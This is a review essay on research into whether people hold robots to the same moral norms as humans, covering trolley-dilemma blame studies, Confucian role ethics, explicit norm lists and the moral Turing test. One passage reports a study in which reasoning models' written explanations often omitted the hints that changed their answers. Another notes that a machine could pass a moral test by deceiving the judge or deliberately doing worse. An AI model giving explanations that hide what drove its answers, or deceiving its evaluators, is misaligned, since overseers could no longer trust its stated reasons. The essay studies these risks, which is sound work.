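People seemed to want the robot to make the sacrifice more than they wanted the man to, and the researchers wrote in their subtitle that people apply different moral norms to human and robot agents. But permissibility judgments are the most direct measure of the norm, and the difference in those could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). The difference in wrongness judgments was much larger (p < 0.001), but Malle and Scheutz reported in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016) that their laboratory had since found it only weakly or not at all.

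### Whether the robot's appearance matters

The participants in 2015 had only read about the robot, so nobody knew what they had pictured. Malle and Scheutz therefore added drawings of the man, a mechanical robot, a humanoid robot or a stationary computer described as an "AI". The text about the two robots was identical.

In the first of three online experiments, with 633 people, participants blamed the man more for switching (48) than for not switching (28). They blamed the mechanical robot more for not switching (31) than for switching (24). They judged the humanoid robot and the AI much as they judged the man. The pattern disappeared when the text emphasised the victim by saying that the train would go "toward the single miner".

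The second experiment had 941 participants and did not replicate the first. People blamed every agent more for switching, including the mechanical robot. In the third, with 423 participants, the man or robot could stop the train by dropping a heavy cart onto the tracks. The original pattern returned weakly. Without pictures, people blamed the robot equally for either choice. The reported p-value for that comparison was 0.031, but an ordinary two-sided test of the same figures gives about 0.06. With pictures, it was 0.08.

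Malle and Scheutz's evidence does not firmly establish their conclusion that people judge only the mechanical robot differently from a human. In the first experiment, judgments of the mechanical robot differed significantly from judgments of the man and judgments of the humanoid robot did not, but a direct comparison of the two robots found no significant difference (p = 0.11). Strangely, people judged a computer with no body the way they judged a man. The researchers suggest that most people have no clear idea of what an "AI" is and fall back on their usual standards, but they did not test this.

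*Moral Uncanny Valley* (2021), by a group at the University of Helsinki, reports a different effect of appearance. According to Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception of the Morality*, people considered a humanoid robot's decisions less ethical than the same decisions by a human or a traditional-looking robot. In the American experiments, a human appearance had led people to treat a robot more like a human. A designer could not use these differing results to choose a robot's face.

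### Same norms, different blame

The next table shows how much more blame people gave for sacrificing one person than for refraining. A negative number means they gave more blame for refraining.

| Experiment | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2015 | 48 | 11 |
| United States, 2016, first experiment (mechanical robot) | 20 | −7 |
| United States, 2016, second experiment (mechanical robot) | 18 | 13 |
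| United States, 2016, third experiment, without pictures | 31 | 0 |
| United States, 2016, third experiment (mechanical robot) | 18 | −5 |
| Japan, 2021 | 16 | 6 |
| Japan and United States, 2021 | 27 | 19 |

The human's number is higher in every row, so the effect is probably real, although several of the differences are not significant on their own. The effect is also small, averaging a quarter of a standard deviation in a series of American studies with more than 3,000 participants cited by Komatsu and colleagues.

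The effect disappeared when Scheutz and Malle told 199 people a version in which the one miner's death was the *means* of saving the others, because hitting him slowed the train. More people thought it was wrong to sacrifice him (36%) than to refrain (16%), and it made no difference whether a man or a robot had made the decision.

Komatsu and colleagues asked 712 people in Japan and 422 in the United States separate questions about norms and blame. Americans were about as likely to let the robot sacrifice one person (55%) as the human (57%). Japanese participants were more likely to let the robot do it (51%) than the human (40%). Across both countries, people blamed the robot more than the human for refraining (24 against 14), but blamed them about equally for acting.

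The researchers have therefore largely given up the claim in their 2015 subtitle. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Malle and Scheutz (2021) conclude that people impose the same norms on artificial and human agents but judge the agents' actual decisions differently. Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz reach the same conclusion in *AI in the Sky*, based on three studies of a military dilemma.

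Malle and Scheutz think people can imagine what it is like for a man to face such a choice, so people see him as justified if he cannot bring himself to kill. They think people cannot imagine the robot's experience and so do not see it as justified in the same way. If this is right, a robot needs to explain its reasons more than a person does. Malle and Phillips found that people blame a robot less when it justifies its decision, which fits this account.

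*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) offers a rival explanation. It describes more than 80 randomised experiments and concludes that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by outcomes. If so, a robot that lets four people die would get more blame simply because the outcome is worse, and a good explanation might not reduce that blame much. To separate the two accounts, researchers could give the human and the robot the same justification and see whether the difference in blame disappears.

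Outside dilemmas, the difference may not exist. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham asked about driving, medicine and military decisions, and found that people blamed both humans and machines more when they violated norms than when they conformed. This is compatible with Malle and Scheutz's explanation, because when someone plainly breaks a norm, there is less justification for an observer to imagine.

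### How far the shared content goes

These results support giving robots human norms as a starting point, but the finding that people apply the same norms to robots covers only participants who were willing to treat the robot as a moral agent. Komatsu and colleagues excluded those who said that a robot was not a proper target of moral judgment, for instance because it only follows its program. This removed 25% of the Americans and 19% of the Japanese who had read about a robot.

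The other limit is that a train dilemma is only one case. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes studies in which people allowed a human, but not a machine, to force medication on a patient, but allowed both to disobey an order that would violate the patient's autonomy. In a story about a rescue at sea, people accepted a human lifeguard saving either two drunk people who had caused the accident or one innocent victim, but condemned a robot for saving the two. Here they were less willing for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save more, whereas in 2015 people had been more willing.

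*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* cites research by Bigman and Gray that found people averse to machines making moral decisions about life and death. This aversion becomes a norm under the 2019 definition if enough people demand that machines leave such decisions to humans. A robot could not learn that norm by copying nurses or soldiers, because they would not have it themselves.

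Asking which norms a community has *for robots* is therefore better than assuming they are the same as its norms for people. Malle and colleagues allow for this when they suggest identifying the norms for a robot "in a particular role in a particular community". Researchers who follow that advice cannot rely only on studies of what people are supposed to do in a library.

### Whether a machine needs a human format

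Malle and colleagues' case for explicit norm representations holds whichever norms the robot should have. They think a machine that has learned only which action is best cannot give a norm as its reason or detect that two norms conflict. People will need it to do both when its behaviour surprises them or when they disagree with its advice.

This is a good argument that the robot must have something it can use to state and compare norms, but it doesn't show that the format must be human. A list of rules in formal logic, like those Bringsjord's group writes, would let a robot state its norms and detect conflicts even if nothing in a human mind resembles it. The human format is also uncertain. Sripada and Stich take seriously the possibility that people store examples of violations instead of rules.

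Language models weaken the argument further. They can put norms into words and predict how people will judge everyday behaviour without being given a table of contexts and actions or a number for the strength of each norm. The 2019 definition requires an agent to know its community's norms, but it doesn't require the agent to store them separately from its other knowledge. A model that can explain what readers in a library expect, and distinguish that expectation from a common habit, arguably meets the definition.

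The best model that Rezaei and colleagues tested in 2025 did much worse than people when norms conflicted. But this is a weakness in judgment. The 2019 argument was that such agents could not represent a conflict at all, and a model does represent one when it writes "helping him would mean getting too close to the mud."

It is harder to tell whether the norm a model states is the one that guides its behaviour. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic studied a similar problem in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to test questions and examined the cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models are now old, and the hints were not norms, but the experiment shows that a fluent explanation can leave out what produced an answer. People's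 explanations can have the same gap, but a hospital would want better from a machine it plans to use on every ward.

The results from *NormGym* are more encouraging. An agent given the local norm in advance completed its task without breaking the norm about nine times out of ten. This suggests that stating a norm to a model can guide its behaviour fairly reliably.

There is still a practical reason to store norms explicitly. A ward manager can read a list, find the entry about entering patients' rooms and correct it. If the norm exists only in a model's billions of parameters, nobody can look it up, and retraining the model to change it may change other behaviour as well. One solution is to keep the robot's norms in a list of ordinary sentences that a language model consults before it acts. The list would be easy to edit, and its design would be based very little on how people store norms.

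### Whose norms count

A robot might start work in a nursing home where the staff talk about residents in front of them as if they were not there, and tell off colleagues for wasting time by including residents. If enough of the staff do both, ignoring residents is a norm of that community under the 2019 definition. A robot that learned its norms from the staff would learn to ignore residents too.

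Malle and colleagues answer a narrower version of this objection by saying that the rest of a community usually compensates for its bad teachers. That reply works for a bad teacher in a good community, but in the nursing home the community itself is the problem, and a teacher who tried to correct the robot would be the one breaking the norm.

Malle and colleagues' recommendation to give robots a starting set of legal, moral and social norms is more helpful. A rule about dignity could come from the law or a professional code and outrank local custom. But somebody has to choose those rules. Malle and colleagues write that science would have to identify them, but science can only establish which norms people have, not which ones they ought to have.

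They also mention that many past communities died out with "suboptimal" systems of norms. But survival is a poor test of whether a norm is good, since slavery lasted for thousands of years in many societies that did not die out because of it.

Robots could make bad norms harder to change. In the 2019 definition, a norm depends partly on how many members of the community follow it, and learners treat common behaviour as evidence of a norm. If a company put ten robots in the nursing home that all ignored residents, a new nurse would see residents ignored more often and have more reason to think this was expected. The next robot would learn from the nurse and the other robots. A designer could reduce this risk by not counting robots' behaviour as evidence of what the community does.

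Even when no bad norm is involved, a community may disagree about what a robot should do. In Komatsu and colleagues' later experiment, only about half of the participants in each country thought that the robot could sacrifice one miner to save four. A view can hardly be called a community's norm when almost half of its members reject it. Malle and colleagues write that most members of a community comply with a genuine norm, but that gives little guidance when opinion is so evenly divided, and the robot would still have to choose.

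### Roles instead of rules

Qin Zhu, Tom Williams and colleagues have proposed an alternative based on Confucian ethics. In this tradition, morality begins with a person's roles, such as parent, friend or minister, and the duties to others that come with each role. People become better by learning to live up to their roles, and those around them are supposed to help. A minister, for example, should speak up when a ruler is about to do wrong.

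*Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot* (2020) argues that a robot should sometimes rebuke a person who makes an unethical request, even if doing so is impolite. The rebuke is meant both to stop the act and to help people reflect on what they do and develop their own virtues.

This gives a better answer to the nursing home case. The role of a care assistant includes an idea of what a *good* care assistant does, which can differ from what the assistants in this home do. The robot could tell a nurse that the resident can hear her and would like to be asked. It would then be criticising the nurse by the standard of her own profession rather than by an outside rule.

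The contrast with norm competence is smaller than it first appears, because the 2019 paper already treats the robot's role, and the roles of the people around it, as part of the context that determines which norms apply. But Malle and colleagues use roles to identify the relevant norms, while Zhu and Williams treat roles as the source of obligations.

Roles do not remove the problem of bad norms, because communities define roles too. Traditional Confucian societies expected wives to obey their husbands, so a robot that helped everybody live up to their traditional role would have helped enforce that obedience. A robot's own role is also unclear. History, training and a professional body shape a nurse's role, but nobody has yet settled what a robot owes a patient.

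The psychological evidence so far is not encouraging. In the dice experiment, run by a team that included Zhu and Williams, Confucian advice reduced cheating when it came from a human but not when it came from a robot. That was a single experiment on advice given in advance, so a rebuke at the right moment could still work better.

### Against a moral Turing test

If robots should have human norms, the obvious test is whether they respond as people do. The philosopher Colin Allen and colleagues discussed such a "moral Turing test" in 2000. A judge asks a hidden human and a hidden machine moral questions, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell them apart.

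In *Against the Moral Turing Test* (2016), Thomas Arnold and Scheutz, who both worked on the Navy project, argue that a machine should not be judged by how well it imitates people. It could pass by deceiving the judge, give acceptable answers based on bad reasoning, or match people while doing worse than it is able to. A rescue robot that sees in the dark and never gets tired should not be excused for missing a survivor just because a human would have missed them.

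Their last point conflicts with a strict reading of the transfer assumption, because a robot limited to human norms would inherit norms that allow for human weakness. The project's aims went beyond imitating humans. One of its questions, listed on Tufts University's website, is where robots may exceed ordinary moral competence.

Language models have made the warning more relevant. In a modified moral Turing test by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2024), 299 American adults rated written judgments about moral and conventional violations without knowing that some came from GPT-4. They rated GPT-4's answers higher than people's on almost every quality, including trustworthiness. Once told that one answer in each pair came from a computer, participants could usually pick it out, so GPT-4 failed the test, perhaps because its answers were better written. Neither result shows how the model would treat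 a patient.

Arnold and Scheutz want designers to *verify* a robot instead, which means building it so that inspectors can follow its reasoning and check in advance that it will behave acceptably. This is hard for any robot that keeps learning, and harder for a language model, whose written reasoning may leave out what led to its decision. But verification is a better reason for explicit norms than resemblance to the human mind, because inspectors cannot check whether a robot will follow its norms unless someone has written them down.
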